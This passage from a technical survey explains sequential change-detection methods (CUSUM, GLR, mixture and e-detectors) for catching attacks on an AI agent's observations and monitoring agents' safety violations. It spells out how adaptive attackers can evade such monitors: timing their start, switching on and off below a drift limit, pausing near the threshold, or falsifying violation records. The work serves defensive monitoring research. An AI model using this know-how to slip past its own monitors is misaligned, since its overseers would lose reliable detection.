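Lorden's criterion is realistic here because an attacker on an agent's observations can usually see the victim's record. Under the criterion, the attacker chooses when to start but then follows the fixed attacked model without reacting to the statistic. It also knows only what the victim knows. If the attacker can see a hidden state that helps predict the coming readings, the worst case must be taken over that state as well.

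The one-sided test has infinite delay under both Pollak's and Lorden's criteria, because its total can fall without limit before the attack. The worst record for CUSUM is one that leaves its statistic at zero, because any positive value is already closer to the alarm threshold. For independent readings, both criteria therefore equal $\mathbb E_1[\tau-1]$, the delay for an attack that starts at the first step, and the victim can estimate it by simulating that one case. For the door sensor, CUSUM is at zero on nearly half of all clean steps, so an attacker who waits for it to reach zero usually has a short wait.

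The choice of criterion also affects experiments. Moustakides warns that a simulation in which the change time does not depend on the observations favours detectors designed for that assumption. For example, a benchmark that always starts its attacks at step 500 would not show how a detector performs against an attacker who watches the observations before deciding when to start.

### The shortest possible delay

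Ideally a detector would have the smallest delay for every change time at once. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, explains that no such rule exists when the constraint is a minimum mean time to false alarm. A victim could make its rule unusually sensitive around step 500, for instance, and pay for that by being less sensitive at other times. Lorden therefore proposed minimising the worst-case delay $J_L$ among all rules with $\mathbb E_0[\tau]\ge\gamma$. In 1971 he showed that, for independent readings with known laws, the smallest achievable value grows as

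$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)}\qquad\text{as }\gamma\to\infty,$$

and that CUSUM achieves it in the limit. Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal for this problem at every $\gamma$, provided that its threshold makes the mean time to false alarm equal to $\gamma$. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule also attains the limit. For Pollak's criterion, Xie and colleagues report that it comes within a constant number of steps of the best possible delay, and that a variant with a specially chosen starting value comes closer still.

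The bound on CUSUM's detection delay follows from its definition. Since $W_n$ is at least as large as the sum that starts at the true change time, CUSUM raises the alarm no later than a one-sided test started at that time. With threshold $\ln\gamma$, the number of steps that test takes is about $\ln\gamma$ divided by the KL divergence.

For the other half, *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) uses an argument about blocks of time. Divide a clean run into blocks of $f$ steps. If the probability of an alarm in each block, given none before, were always above $f/\gamma$, the first alarm would come in fewer than $\gamma$ steps on average. So at least one block has a probability of at most $f/\gamma$. Let the attack begin at the start of that block, at step $k$. Any record whose log-likelihood ratio since $k$ is at most $c$ is at most $e^c$ times as probable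 under attack as in a clean run, so

$$P_k(\tau<k+f\mid\tau\ge k)\;\le\;e^{c}\,\frac{f}{\gamma}+P_k(\text{the ratio passes } c \text{ within } f \text{ steps}).$$

If $f$ is slightly less than $\ln\gamma/D(p_1\|p_0)$, the evidence in the block will probably stay below $\ln\gamma$. Some choice of $c$ then makes both terms on the right small when $\gamma$ is large, so the alarm is unlikely to go off within the block, whatever rule the victim uses.

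For the door sensor, with its divergence of 0.154 nats per step, a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 steps gives

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.154}\approx\frac{9.21}{0.154}\approx60\text{ steps}.$$

Multiplying $\gamma$ by ten adds $\ln 10/0.154\approx15$ steps to the detection delay. CUSUM works well in practice because the delay grows linearly with the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

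The formula is a first approximation, and here the threshold it gives is too high. In a clean run the door sensor's statistic returns to zero about every two steps, and after each return it has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of reaching 9.21 before the next. The mean time to false alarm is therefore about 144,000 steps, far more than the 10,000 required. A victim that calibrates the threshold exactly can lower it to about 6.5, which reduces the delay to about 40 steps. This 20-step reduction hardly changes as $\gamma$ grows, so it becomes a smaller fraction of the delay.

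The calculation also assumes that the attack stays the same as $\gamma$ increases. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) show in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* that the law fails if the attacker weakens the attack as $\gamma$ grows.

### Observations that depend on the past

An agent's readings depend on its earlier readings and actions, which Lorden's theorem does not allow. Tze Leung Lai extended the result in 1998. CUSUM keeps its form, with increments that are conditional on the record, like those the victim already computes. As Xie and colleagues summarise the theorem, the main condition is that the average increment after the change settles at a positive constant $I$ wherever the change falls. Large deviations from $I$ must also become rare fast enough for their probabilities to have a finite sum. Under these conditions the smallest possible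 delay grows as

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

for both Pollak's and Lorden's criteria, and CUSUM with threshold $\ln\gamma$ achieves it in the limit.

The best possible delay is inversely proportional to the constant $I$, the information rate, so Russo and Proutiere use $I$ as their measure of stealth. A robot that passes the attacked door once every ten steps has an information rate of about 0.0154 and needs roughly 600 steps to detect the attack instead of 60. An attacker who starts just after the robot has passed gains at most nine more steps, which is small compared with 600. Russo and Proutiere apply the theorem to Markov decision processes in which every policy keeps returning to every state. If the robot could stay away from the door for an unlimited time, the average increment would not settle at the same rate for every change time, and the theorem would not apply.

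Lai's result holds only in the limit of large $\gamma$, unlike Moustakides's theorem for independent readings. A rule that uses the robot's position could do better at moderate $\gamma$, for the same reason that the best thresholds of a two-sided test vary with the state.

When the door's state is hidden and the attacker reverses some genuine readings, the increment depends on the victim's belief about the door, which depends on when the attack began. An exact maximum over start times would therefore need a separate filter for every possible start. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) uses an approximation to detect false meter readings in an electricity network. Its detector runs one Kalman filter that assumes no attack and another that assumes an attack since the last reset. Whenever CUSUM resets to zero, the detector overwrites the second filter's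 estimate with the first's, so computation per step stays constant.

### Setting the threshold

The usual method is to choose $\gamma$, the shortest mean time to a false alarm that the victim can tolerate, and set $h=\ln\gamma$. The guarantee that the mean time is at least $\gamma$ also holds for dependent readings, because it requires only that the expected likelihood ratio of each new reading be at most one. The exact threshold is lower, but finding it requires simulating the clean environment, and an error in the simulator then becomes an error in the false-alarm rate.

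A rule can have a long mean time to false alarm and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a rule that tosses a coin at the start, raises the alarm at once on heads and waits 20,000 steps to raise it on tails has a mean time to false alarm of about 10,000 steps, yet half of its clean runs end immediately. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that a rule based on an e-detector with threshold $\gamma$ on the likelihood-ratio scale has a probability of at most $t/\gamma$ of raising a false alarm within the first $t$ steps. This bound covers both CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts. With $\gamma=10{,}000$, at most 1% of clean runs raise an alarm in the first 100 steps. Ramdas also proves a version for a monitoring period whose length depends on the data, with the expected length in place of $t$.

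Many operators care about the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period, such as a working shift. Xie and colleagues note that the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential when the threshold is high, so this chance is about $1-e^{-m/\mathbb E_0[\tau]}$ for a shift of $m$ steps. With a shift of 1,000 steps and a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 steps, it is 9.5%. Reducing it to 1% requires raising the mean to about 100,000 steps, which adds about 15 steps to the detection delay.

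Lai proposed limiting the false-alarm probability to at most $\alpha$ in every window of $m$ steps. *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) notes that this is a stronger requirement than a long mean time to a false alarm, provided that $m$ is suitably chosen. With $\alpha=1\%$ and $m=1{,}000$, at least 99% of clean runs have no false alarm in the first window, at least 98% have none in the first two, and so on, so the mean exceeds 49,000 steps. A long mean does not guarantee a low false-alarm probability in every window, as the coin-tossing rule shows. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review of Lai's work, gives $\ln(2m/\alpha)$ as the threshold for a version of CUSUM that looks back only over the last $m$ readings. With the same $\alpha$ and $m$, the threshold is 12.2 nats and the expected delay is about 79 steps.

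### Why false alarms are unavoidable

In a clean run that never ends, CUSUM raises a false alarm with probability one. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) gives this as the reason for limiting the rate of false alarms instead of the probability of ever having one. Under fairly mild conditions, every rule with a bounded worst-case delay is also certain to raise a false alarm eventually in such a run.

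Assume that, given no earlier alarm, the average delay is at most $d$ for every change time. Assume also that no increment exceeds some number $B$, so no reading is more than $e^B$ times as probable under attack as in a clean run. Take a window of $m\ge2d$ steps that begins at step $k$. If an attack starts at $k$, the probability that the delay reaches $m$ is at most $d/m\le\tfrac12$, so the alarm goes off within the window at least half the time. Any record of these $m$ steps is at least $e^{-Bm}$ times as probable in a clean run as under attack, and hence

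$$P_0(\tau<k+m\mid\tau\ge k)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,e^{-Bm}.$$

The same bound holds for every later window, so the probability that a clean run gets through $j$ windows without an alarm is at most $(1-\tfrac12e^{-Bm})^j$, which tends to zero as $j$ grows.

The condition on $B$ is essential because, if attacked readings were impossible in a clean run, the victim could detect every attack at once and never raise a false alarm. With ordinary noisy sensors, attacked readings can also occur in a clean run, so a victim that limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm must accept a delay that grows without limit as the change time gets later.

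The victim can make the detection delay grow slowly with the attack's start time by averaging the likelihood ratios over each possible start $k$, with weights $w_k=6/(\pi^2k^2)$ that sum to one. This average is an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$ keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below $\alpha$. An attack that starts at step $k$ must then produce about $\ln(1/\alpha)+\ln(1/w_k)$ nats of evidence to trigger the alarm. For the door sensor with $\alpha=1\%$, the delay is about 93 steps if the attack starts at step 100 and 153 steps if it starts at step 10,000. The one-sided test would need 7,600 steps to detect the later attack.

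No rule can entirely avoid logarithmic growth in the detection delay. *High Probability Latency Sequential Change Detection over an Unknown Finite Horizon* (2024) considers a run of $T$ steps with a fixed limit on the total false-alarm probability. Some block of the run must receive only a small share of this probability, about the block's length divided by $T$, and an attack that starts there takes a time proportional to $\ln T$ to detect. The delay can be much longer for victims that know less about the two models. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a scheme that uses all the readings so far to compute a set of plausible values for an unknown parameter after each step, and raises the alarm when these sets have no value in common. The scheme's delay grows as the square root of the change time.

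A limit on the rate of false alarms is usually better for an agent that runs for months, because the detection delay stays the same no matter how late the attack starts. The operator then has to plan for false alarms, for example by having the agent check a second sensor before it stops work.

### Attacks that switch on and off

All these results assume that the attack continues once it has begun. An attacker who pauses lets genuine readings bring CUSUM back down. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* analyses this with the average increments. The statistic has no upward drift if the fall during the pauses at least cancels the rise during the bursts, which limits the share of time that the attack can be active to

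$$\frac{D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)}{D(p_0\,\|\,p_1)+D(p_1\,\|\,p_0)}.$$

For the door sensor, the limit is $0.116/(0.116+0.154)\approx43\%$. At that share, the overall flip rate is 18.6% and the drift is zero. An attacker who is active at every second step exceeds the limit, so the statistic rises by about 0.019 nats per step on average and reaches 9.21 after roughly 500 steps.

An attacker that stays under the limit can still be detected, because it controls only the average, and a chance run of flips can take the statistic over the threshold. Long pauses are less useful against CUSUM than against the one-sided test, because CUSUM stops falling at zero, while the one-sided total keeps falling and makes room for a longer burst afterwards. An attacker that can compute the statistic is more dangerous, since it can pause whenever the value gets close to the threshold.

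In systems with a filter, the evidence may keep rising after a burst ends. The smart-grid paper points out that the false readings skew the filter that assumes no attack, so its predictions stay wrong for a while after genuine readings resume. The attacker must therefore make its bursts weaker or shorter.

To catch short bursts, the paper adds a Shewhart test, which raises the alarm when a single increment is large enough, regardless of earlier readings. *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (Moustakides, 2014) proves that this is the best rule when only an alarm on the first attacked reading counts as a success. The test suits sensors for which one false reading can be very unlikely in a clean run. It is useless for the door sensor, because the most suspicious reading possible is a flip, and one in ten clean readings is a flip.

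The paper also adds a chi-squared test, which checks whether the values in a sliding window occur about as often as the clean model predicts. A similar count would help with the door. In 200 clean readings the victim expects about 20 flips, with a standard deviation of 4.2. An attacker who is active 43% of the time produces about 37.

The combined detector raises the alarm as soon as any of its three tests does, so it raises more false alarms than any of them alone. If each test has a mean time to false alarm of 10,000 steps and their false alarms seldom coincide, the combination has one about every 3,300 steps. Restoring the original rate requires tripling each test's mean time to false alarm. For CUSUM, this raises the threshold by $\ln3\approx1.1$ nats, which adds about seven steps of delay.

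Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, focus on attacks that come in several separate episodes with unknown starts and lengths. The victim succeeds if it raises the alarm within $\xi$ readings of the start of any episode. Each episode lasts at least $\xi$ readings, the readings are independent, and the victim knows their distributions with and without an attack. For one natural measure of average success, they prove that the best rule adds up the likelihood ratios of all starts within the last $\xi$ readings. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts sum without its older terms, and with $\xi=1$ it becomes the Shewhart test. For longer windows, the best threshold varies with the most recent readings, because a victim with promising evidence may gain by waiting for another reading.

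In the limit of rare false alarms, a fixed threshold is good enough once the window is longer than about $\ln\gamma/D(p_1\|p_0)$. For the door sensor at $\gamma=10{,}000$, this is again 60 readings. A burst of 20 attacked readings produces about 3.1 nats of evidence on average, a third of the CUSUM threshold of 9.2, so the victim will usually miss it. Repeated bursts give the victim more chances to detect the attack, but if the pauses are long enough for the statistic to return to zero, the victim has to start gathering evidence again each time.

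## Tests when the form of the attack is unknown

Most of the tests so far score the observations against one attacked model that the victim specified in advance, but the victim rarely knows which attack to expect. Someone attacking the door sensor might fabricate readings that flip 30% of the time, 15% of the time, or hardly ever.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose that the attacked observations follow a law $q$, but the victim scores them with a guess $p_1$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits the expected increment in two:

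$$\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{p_1(o)}{p_0(o)}=D(q\,\|\,p_0)-D(q\,\|\,p_1).$$

Halme, Poor and Koivunen (2026), in *Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, base their detector on this identity. The first term is the evidence per step that the victim would collect if it knew the attack, and the second is the loss from guessing wrong. If the loss exceeds the evidence, the total falls during the attack, as it does in a clean run.

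A guess that is nearly right reduces the drift only slightly. If the victim expects flips 30% of the time and the attacker produces them 40% of the time, the drift is $0.311-0.023=0.289$ nats per step, 7% less than with a correct guess. If the attacker produces them only 15% of the time, the drift is negative, at $0.012-0.061=-0.049$. The one-sided test with a threshold of 100 then raises the alarm in only 12% to 18% of attacked runs, however long they last. CUSUM eventually raises it after a chance cluster of flips, but the delay grows roughly as $\gamma^{0.37}$ instead of $\ln\gamma$.

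The test does worse against an attack in the other direction. If the attacker hides most of the door's movements, so that the reading flips only 2% of the time, the drift is $0.051-0.276=-0.224$. This is more negative than the $-0.116$ of a clean run, so the alarm is less likely with an attacker than without one. A test designed for this attack would detect it in about 90 steps.

### Maximizing over attacks

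The oldest remedy is the generalized likelihood ratio, or GLR. After each reading, the victim considers every attack in some set $\mathcal Q$ and every possible start, and keeps the combination that fits best:

$$G_n=\max_{1\le k\le n}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\;\sum_{i=k}^{n}\ln\frac{q(o_i\mid h_{i-1},a_{i-1})}{p_0(o_i\mid h_{i-1},a_{i-1})}.$$

The test raises the alarm when $G_n$ reaches a threshold. For the door sensor, the best-fitting flip rate for a stretch of $m$ readings with $K$ flips is $K/m$, and the sum is $m$ times the KL divergence between a flip rate of $K/m$ and one of 0.1. Four flips in a row give 9.2 nats, and sixty readings without a flip give 6.3, so the statistic responds whether an attacker adds flips or removes them.

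Shin and colleagues point out that the memory and computing time for this rule grow at least in proportion to the length of the record, because every past step remains a possible start. Halme and colleagues note that fast algorithms exist for special cases, such as a shift in the mean of Gaussian readings. Otherwise, the victim usually considers only starts within a window of the last $W$ readings, so the work per step stops growing. The window must be long enough for the evidence to reach the threshold, which at 9.2 nats takes about 60 readings for the 30% attack and about 750 for the 15% attack. The best $W$ therefore depends on the strength of the attack, which the victim does not know.

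Russo and Proutiere ran a windowed GLR test alongside a CUSUM test designed for the known attack. In their simulation, the attacker altered the orders placed by a stockroom management program. An attack designed to have a low information rate took about three times as long to detect as one limited only in how far it could change each order, although the two did similar damage. For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Zhou and Hu suggest a GLR test in which the defender estimates the attack from its filter's prediction errors and inserts the estimate into the likelihood ratio.

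The threshold is hard to set for all these tests because Ville's inequality no longer applies. After one clean reading of the door sensor, the maximized ratio is 10 if the reading is a flip and 10/9 if it is not, so it averages 2 instead of 1. Its average over clean runs grows to about 13 after 100 readings and about 40 after 1,000. If a clean run continues forever, the maximized ratio passes every threshold with probability one.

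The victim therefore needs a higher threshold, and usually has to find it by simulating the clean environment or by using approximations that hold when false alarms are very rare. For a run of known length $T$, *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) shows that a GLR test can keep the false-alarm probability below a chosen level, with a detection delay of order $\ln T$, even when the distributions before and after the change are both unknown.

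### Averaging over attacks

Instead of picking the best-fitting attack, the victim can take a weighted average of the likelihood ratios of all the attacks it considers possible. It chooses attacks $q_1,\dots,q_J$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_J$ that sum to one, updates the likelihood ratio $L_n(q_j)$ of each attack after every reading, and raises the alarm when

$$M_n=\sum_{j=1}^{J}w_j\,L_n(q_j)$$

reaches $1/\alpha$. Each ratio is a martingale in clean runs. Because the victim fixed the weights before the first reading, the average is a martingale too, so Ville's bound holds with its usual threshold.

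No term in the sum $M_n$ is negative, so $M_n$ is at least $w_jL_n(q_j)$ for every $j$. If the true attack is on the list with weight $w_j$, then $\ln M_n is at most $\ln(1/w_j)$ below that attack's log-likelihood ratio. With ten equally weighted attacks, this gap is at most 2.3 nats, or about 15 extra steps against the 30% attack. If the true attack lies between two on the list, the victim also loses a little evidence at every step, as given by the formula for a wrong guess.

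The victim can also average over a continuous range. With equal weight on every flip rate from 0 to 1, the average after $K$ flips in $n$ steps is

$$M_n=\frac{K!\,(n-K)!}{(n+1)!}\cdot\frac{1}{0.1^K\,0.9^{\,n-K}}.$$

For 30 flips in 100 steps, its logarithm is 13.2 nats, compared with 15.4 for a victim that knew the flip rate was 30%. The difference grows only as half the logarithm of $n$. The table gives approximate detection times for an attack present from the start, using a threshold of 100 and ignoring overshoot.

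| True flip rate under attack | Steps if the victim assumes 30% | Steps if the victim knows the rate | Steps with the average over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost never detected | 90 | 150 |
| 15% | usually never detected | 380 | 610 |
| 30% | 30 | 30 | 38 |
| 40% | 16 | 15 | 17 |

The maximized ratio is always at least as large as the averaged ratio, but this is not a real advantage. Dividing it by 13, its average on clean data, gives a valid test for a record of exactly 100 readings. This lowers the log of the ratio by 2.6 nats, slightly more than the 2.2 nats lost by averaging in the example above.

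Averaging requires more evidence when the attack has many unknown features. Each unknown number adds roughly half the logarithm of the number of readings that bear on it. A robot whose attacker could alter a hundred separate transition probabilities might need around 200 extra nats of evidence if it gave all the possibilities equal weight. It would do better to put most of the weight on a few attacks that would serve an attacker's purpose. The test can also miss attacks that the average leaves out. An average over flip rates depends on the number of flips but not on their order, so it would miss an attacker who kept the rate at 10% but made the flips come in pairs.

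If the attack may start at any time, the victim must also allow for an unknown start time. *Change, dependence, and discovery* describes Lai's solution, a window-limited mixture CUSUM, which computes the average for each possible start time within a sliding window and takes the largest.

### Predicting the next reading

A plug-in test estimates the attack as it goes along. Before reading $n$ arrives, the victim uses the record to choose a predictive distribution $\hat p_n$ for it. It then takes the reading and updates a CUSUM statistic:

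$$S_n=\max(S_{n-1},0)+\ln\frac{\hat p_n(o_n)}{p_0(o_n)}.$$

The expected ratio for each reading in a clean run is one, however bad the prediction is, because the victim fixes the prediction before it sees the reading. Halme and colleagues conclude that an alarm threshold of $\ln\gamma$ gives a mean time to false alarm of at least $\gamma$ for any method of prediction. The GLR has no such guarantee because its estimate of the attack depends on the reading being scored.

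For the door sensor, a natural prediction after $K$ flips in $n$ steps is that the next reading will flip with probability $(K+1)/(n+2)$. Multiplying the resulting ratios together, without any resets, gives exactly the average over all flip rates from the previous section, so the victim can compute that average with two counters. Without the added constants, the predicted probability would be $K/n$, which is zero until the victim has seen a flip, so the first flip would send the likelihood ratio to zero.

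In other models the two methods differ. Suppose the readings are Gaussian with variance 1 and the attack shifts their mean by an unknown amount. The simple plug-in predicts with the average of the last $m$ readings and variance 1, as if the average were exact. A better prediction uses variance $1+1/m$ to account for the error in the average. The expected loss per step is $1/(2m)$ nats for the plug-in and $\tfrac12\ln(1+1/m)$ for the better prediction. These are 0.50 and 0.35 after one attacked reading and nearly equal after ten, so the improvement is greatest just after an attack begins.

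Choosing how much of the record to use is harder. A long window can include genuine readings from before the attack, which pull the estimate towards the clean model, while a short window makes the estimate noisy. Estimating one unknown number from $w$ readings reduces the statistic's upward drift by roughly $1/(2w)$ nats per step. With a window of 10 readings, this is about a third of the 0.154 nats available against the 30% attack. Against the 15% attack, only 0.012 nats are available, and even a window of 40 readings loses all of it, so the statistic does not drift upward.

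Some methods restart the estimate whenever the statistic returns to zero, and others use a fixed window. Halme and colleagues run several windows in parallel and average their predictions, giving the most weight to the windows that have recently predicted best. The short windows respond first, and the longer ones gain weight as attacked readings accumulate. Halme and colleagues prove that the detection delay is the best possible, to first order, in the limit of rare false alarms. They also prove that the remaining term in their bound grows more slowly than for any single fixed window, even one chosen with knowledge of the attack. Their analysis assumes that the readings are independent and that the victim knows the clean model exactly.

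It also assumes that the attack follows one law after it starts. An attacker who alternates between bursts of flips and long stretches without any can keep the estimate out of date. Each prediction then reflects the previous phase, and the formula for a wrong guess applies, with the victim's estimate as the guess.

### E-detectors

A victim that doesn't know when the attack will start can run a new test from every step. Shin and colleagues turn this into a general method. For each step $j$, the victim starts an e-process $E^{(j)}$, a running measure of evidence whose expected value in clean runs is at most one at any stopping time. The e-detector is the sum of all the processes started so far:

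$$R_n=\sum_{j=1}^{n}E^{(j)}_n.$$

The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is the special case in which the e-processes are likelihood ratios for a known attack. The e-processes can also be likelihood ratios averaged over possible attacks, or products of plug-in ratios. The rule's false-alarm bound still holds for these choices. With a threshold of $\gamma$, the mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$, because when there is no attack, each e-process that has started by the time of the alarm adds at most one to the expected sum.

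The general method has to update $n$ processes at step $n$. If every process multiplies its value by the same factor at each step, the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion applies and the victim needs to store only one number. Plug-in ratios have this form if all the processes share one prediction. To average over ten attacks, the victim needs to store one number for each attack and average the ten, which works because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The victim can also use the largest process instead of the sum, as CUSUM does. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the victim cannot calibrate a threshold by simulation.

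The false-alarm guarantee requires no assumptions about the attack. It holds even if the attacker watches the record, decides when to start, and chooses false readings in response to what it has seen. The bounds on detection delay apply to fewer attacks, since most assume that the attacked readings are independent of earlier ones.

E-detectors don't need a full probability model of the observations either. Suppose the victim knows only that a reading $x$ lies between 0 and 1 and that its mean in a clean run is at most $m$. The factor $1+\lambda(x-m)$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and $1/m$, is never negative and has an expected value of at most one in clean runs, so products of such factors are e-processes. Shin and colleagues tested a method of this general kind on the results of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They defined the normal state as an average points difference of $-1$ or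 worse, assumed only that no game's difference exceeded 80 points, and required a mean time to false alarm of at least 1,000 games. The detector raised the alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

This version still requires the victim to divide the possible laws into clean and attacked ones. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove that requirement. For every law that might describe the whole record, the victim computes a sum of e-processes that test that law, and takes the smallest sum. It raises the alarm only when no single law explains all the readings. The usual false-alarm bounds for a threshold of $\gamma$ still hold. Saha and Ramdas work out the test for a two-state chain, which is the form of the door sensor's readings.

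Such a victim can detect an attack only as a change in the law of its readings. If the attack begins with the first reading, as when somebody compromises a robot before its first day of work, the attacked law fits the whole record and the test gives no protection. Their results on detection delay therefore concern changes that come late, after a clean stretch much longer than $\ln\gamma$ steps.

### Testing trajectories against a target policy

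*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* averages the likelihood ratios of players' actions in games where those actions change the state. The paper tests only whether the players comply with a given policy, which may be a previously computed equilibrium. It does not directly check that the players are in equilibrium, meaning that none could gain by changing its own policy, because that would require knowing how the game would have gone under every alternative.

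A monitor keeps one such ratio for each player. With $n$ players, it raises the alarm when any of the ratios reaches $n/\alpha$. If all the players comply, the probability that it ever raises the alarm is at most $\alpha$. If the form of the deviation is unknown, the monitor averages each player's ratios over a range of possible deviations, and this bound still holds.

In one experiment, a predator on a ten-by-ten grid was supposed to move at random but instead followed a chasing rule with weight $\varepsilon$. The monitor was not given $\varepsilon$, so it averaged over a set of candidate values. Its detection time scaled as $1/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the paper's theory. The KL divergence between the expected and actual policies shrinks with the square of $\varepsilon$, so a deviation half as strong takes about four times as long to detect. A monitor that was given the size of the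 deviation showed the same scaling in a simulated soccer game.

The same reasoning applies to attacks on observations, with the probabilities of observations replacing those of actions. But little was unknown in the predator experiment. The monitor had the exact target policy and the form of the deviation, and lacked only the deviation's strength, a single number. The predator also did not change its behaviour in response to the monitor.

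### Limiting the damage from an attacker who adapts

Averaging also gives a guarantee against attackers who do react. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* proves this for a monitor that reads a trusted record of whether each task ended in a safety violation, rather than the agent's raw observations. The operator chooses a tolerated violation rate $p_0$ and a number of tasks $H$. The monitor computes likelihood ratios against $p_0$ for $H$ evenly spaced higher rates, averages them with equal weight, and stops the agent permanently when the average reaches $1/\alpha$. If an unattacked agent's violation probability never exceeds $p_0$, the false alarm probability is at most $\alpha$.

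Suppose that the record shows $K$ violations in $t$ tasks and no alarm yet. The average is below $1/\alpha$, so none of the $H$ ratios in it can be as large as $H/\alpha$. One of them belongs to a rate very close to the observed share $K/t$, and its logarithm is almost $t$ times the KL divergence between a violation rate of $K/t$ and one of $p_0$. Writing $d$ for that divergence,

$$t\,d<\ln\frac H\alpha+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon=\frac{1-p_0}{4p_0},$$

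where $\epsilon$ allows for the spacing between the rates. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that $d$ is at least $2(K/t-p_0)^2$. If $K/t$ is above $p_0$, it follows that

$$K-p_0t<\sqrt{\frac t2\Big(\ln\frac H\alpha+\epsilon\Big)}.$$

The paper uses a separate argument for shares very close to $p_0$ or $1$ and obtains the same bound for $H\ge8$. The task that triggers the alarm can add at most one more violation.

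This argument depends only on which records are possible without an alarm, not on the attacker's strategy, so it holds for an attacker who knows the rule, sees the current value and adjusts every move. The excess over the tolerated rate grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of tasks.

A monitor with one fixed alternative has no comparable bound. In the paper's example, the tolerated violation rate is 22.5% and the alternative is 88%. An attacker can then cause violations in almost 58% of tasks without making the statistic drift upward on average. Over 100 tasks, the best possible attacker causes an average of 35.2 more violations than the tolerated number, compared with 13.7 under the averaging monitor.

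Against the single 30% alternative, an attacker who sees the ratio can sustain a flip rate of 18.6% on the door sensor. By the same reasoning, averaging over all rates lowers this limit. A record of 1,000 steps can then contain at most about 14% flips without reaching a threshold of 100, and a record of 10,000 steps at most about 11.3%.

In the paper's experiment with live AI agents, which covered 48 matched deployments of 24 tasks each, the averaging monitor cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. The fixed-alternative monitor allowed 4.71, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two monitors was 0.42 to 1.35. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

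Much of the reduction in violations came from running fewer tasks. The averaging monitor halted 45 of the 48 attacked deployments, and the average number of tasks executed per deployment fell from 24 to 12.21. Violations per executed task also fell, from 50% to 31%. At a rate of 50%, the shorter deployments would have had about 6.1 violations each, so running fewer tasks accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The guarantee also depends on an accurate record of violations, because an attacker who could falsify the record could hide violations from the monitor.

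## Detectors that learn normal behaviour from data

The door sensor has only two possible readings, and the victim knows how often each should occur. Most agents don't know this about their observations. Sun and colleagues give their game-playing agents images of 84 by 84 grey pixels, and nobody can write down the probability of the next frame, let alone of the next web page that a search tool returns. The victim has to learn from recorded clean runs. It can estimate the clean probabilities or compute an anomaly score, a number that tends to be unusual when something is wrong.

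### When the clean model is wrong

Suppose that clean readings follow $p_0$, but the victim scores them with an estimate $\hat p_0$. The expected increment in a clean run is then

$$\mathbb E_0\Big[\ln\frac{p_1(o)}{\hat p_0(o)}\Big]=D(p_0\,\|\,\hat p_0)-D(p_0\,\|\,p_1).$$

With a perfect estimate, the first term is zero and the drift is negative as before. If the estimate is further from the truth than the attacked model is, the drift is positive even without an attack. The one-sided total then eventually passes any threshold. With CUSUM, the time to a false alarm then grows linearly with the threshold instead of exponentially.

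Suppose a victim believes that the door reading flips 10% of the time in clean runs and 30% of the time under attack. If the clean rate is really 20%, the statistic rises by an average of 0.019 nats per step, and CUSUM with a threshold of 9.2 raises a false alarm about every 230 steps, when the operator had asked for at most one per 10,000. A clean rate of 12% does much less harm, because the statistic still falls by an average of 0.089 nats per step. The mean time to false alarm drops from about 144,000 steps at the assumed 10% rate to roughly 20,000, which still meets the requirement.

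But the same small error causes false alarms in a test that allows for any attack. Such a test averages the likelihood ratio over all flip rates, including 12%, which fits the clean readings better than 10% does, by 0.0021 nats per step. The averaged ratio typically passes 100 after about 4,000 clean steps, and every clean run that goes on long enough ends in an alarm. The test correctly detects that the readings don't follow the victim's model, but it can't distinguish a slightly wrong model from an attacker who has raised the flip rate from 10% to 12%, because both produce the same readings.

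More clean data reduces the error. A model with $d$ unknown numbers, fitted to $N$ independent clean readings, has an average error of about $d/(2N)$ nats per reading. Over $n$ monitored steps this adds up to $nd/(2N)$, so keeping the total below half a nat takes more than $nd$ clean readings. For the door, 240 clean readings would typically leave an error as large as the one in the last example.

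This formula doesn't hold exactly for neural networks, but images make the problem worse. The error for a frame is the sum of the errors for its pixels, each predicted from the ones before it. With 7,056 pixels, an average error of a thousandth of a nat per pixel adds up to about 7 nats per frame, more than the 4.6 nats needed to reach a likelihood-ratio threshold of 100.

### Scores in place of likelihoods

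The simplest score is the surprise of a reading, $-\ln\hat p_0(o)$. It uses only the clean-run probability from the likelihood ratio, so the victim doesn't need a model of the attack. For the door sensor, the average surprise is 0.33 nats in a clean run and 0.76 nats under the attacker who fabricates flips 30% of the time. It falls to 0.15 nats under the attacker who hides most of the flips, so a detector that flags only high surprise would miss this attack.

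For robots and simulated physics, a network usually predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the score is the prediction error. If the errors are Gaussian, the surprise is half the square of the error in standard deviations, plus a constant.

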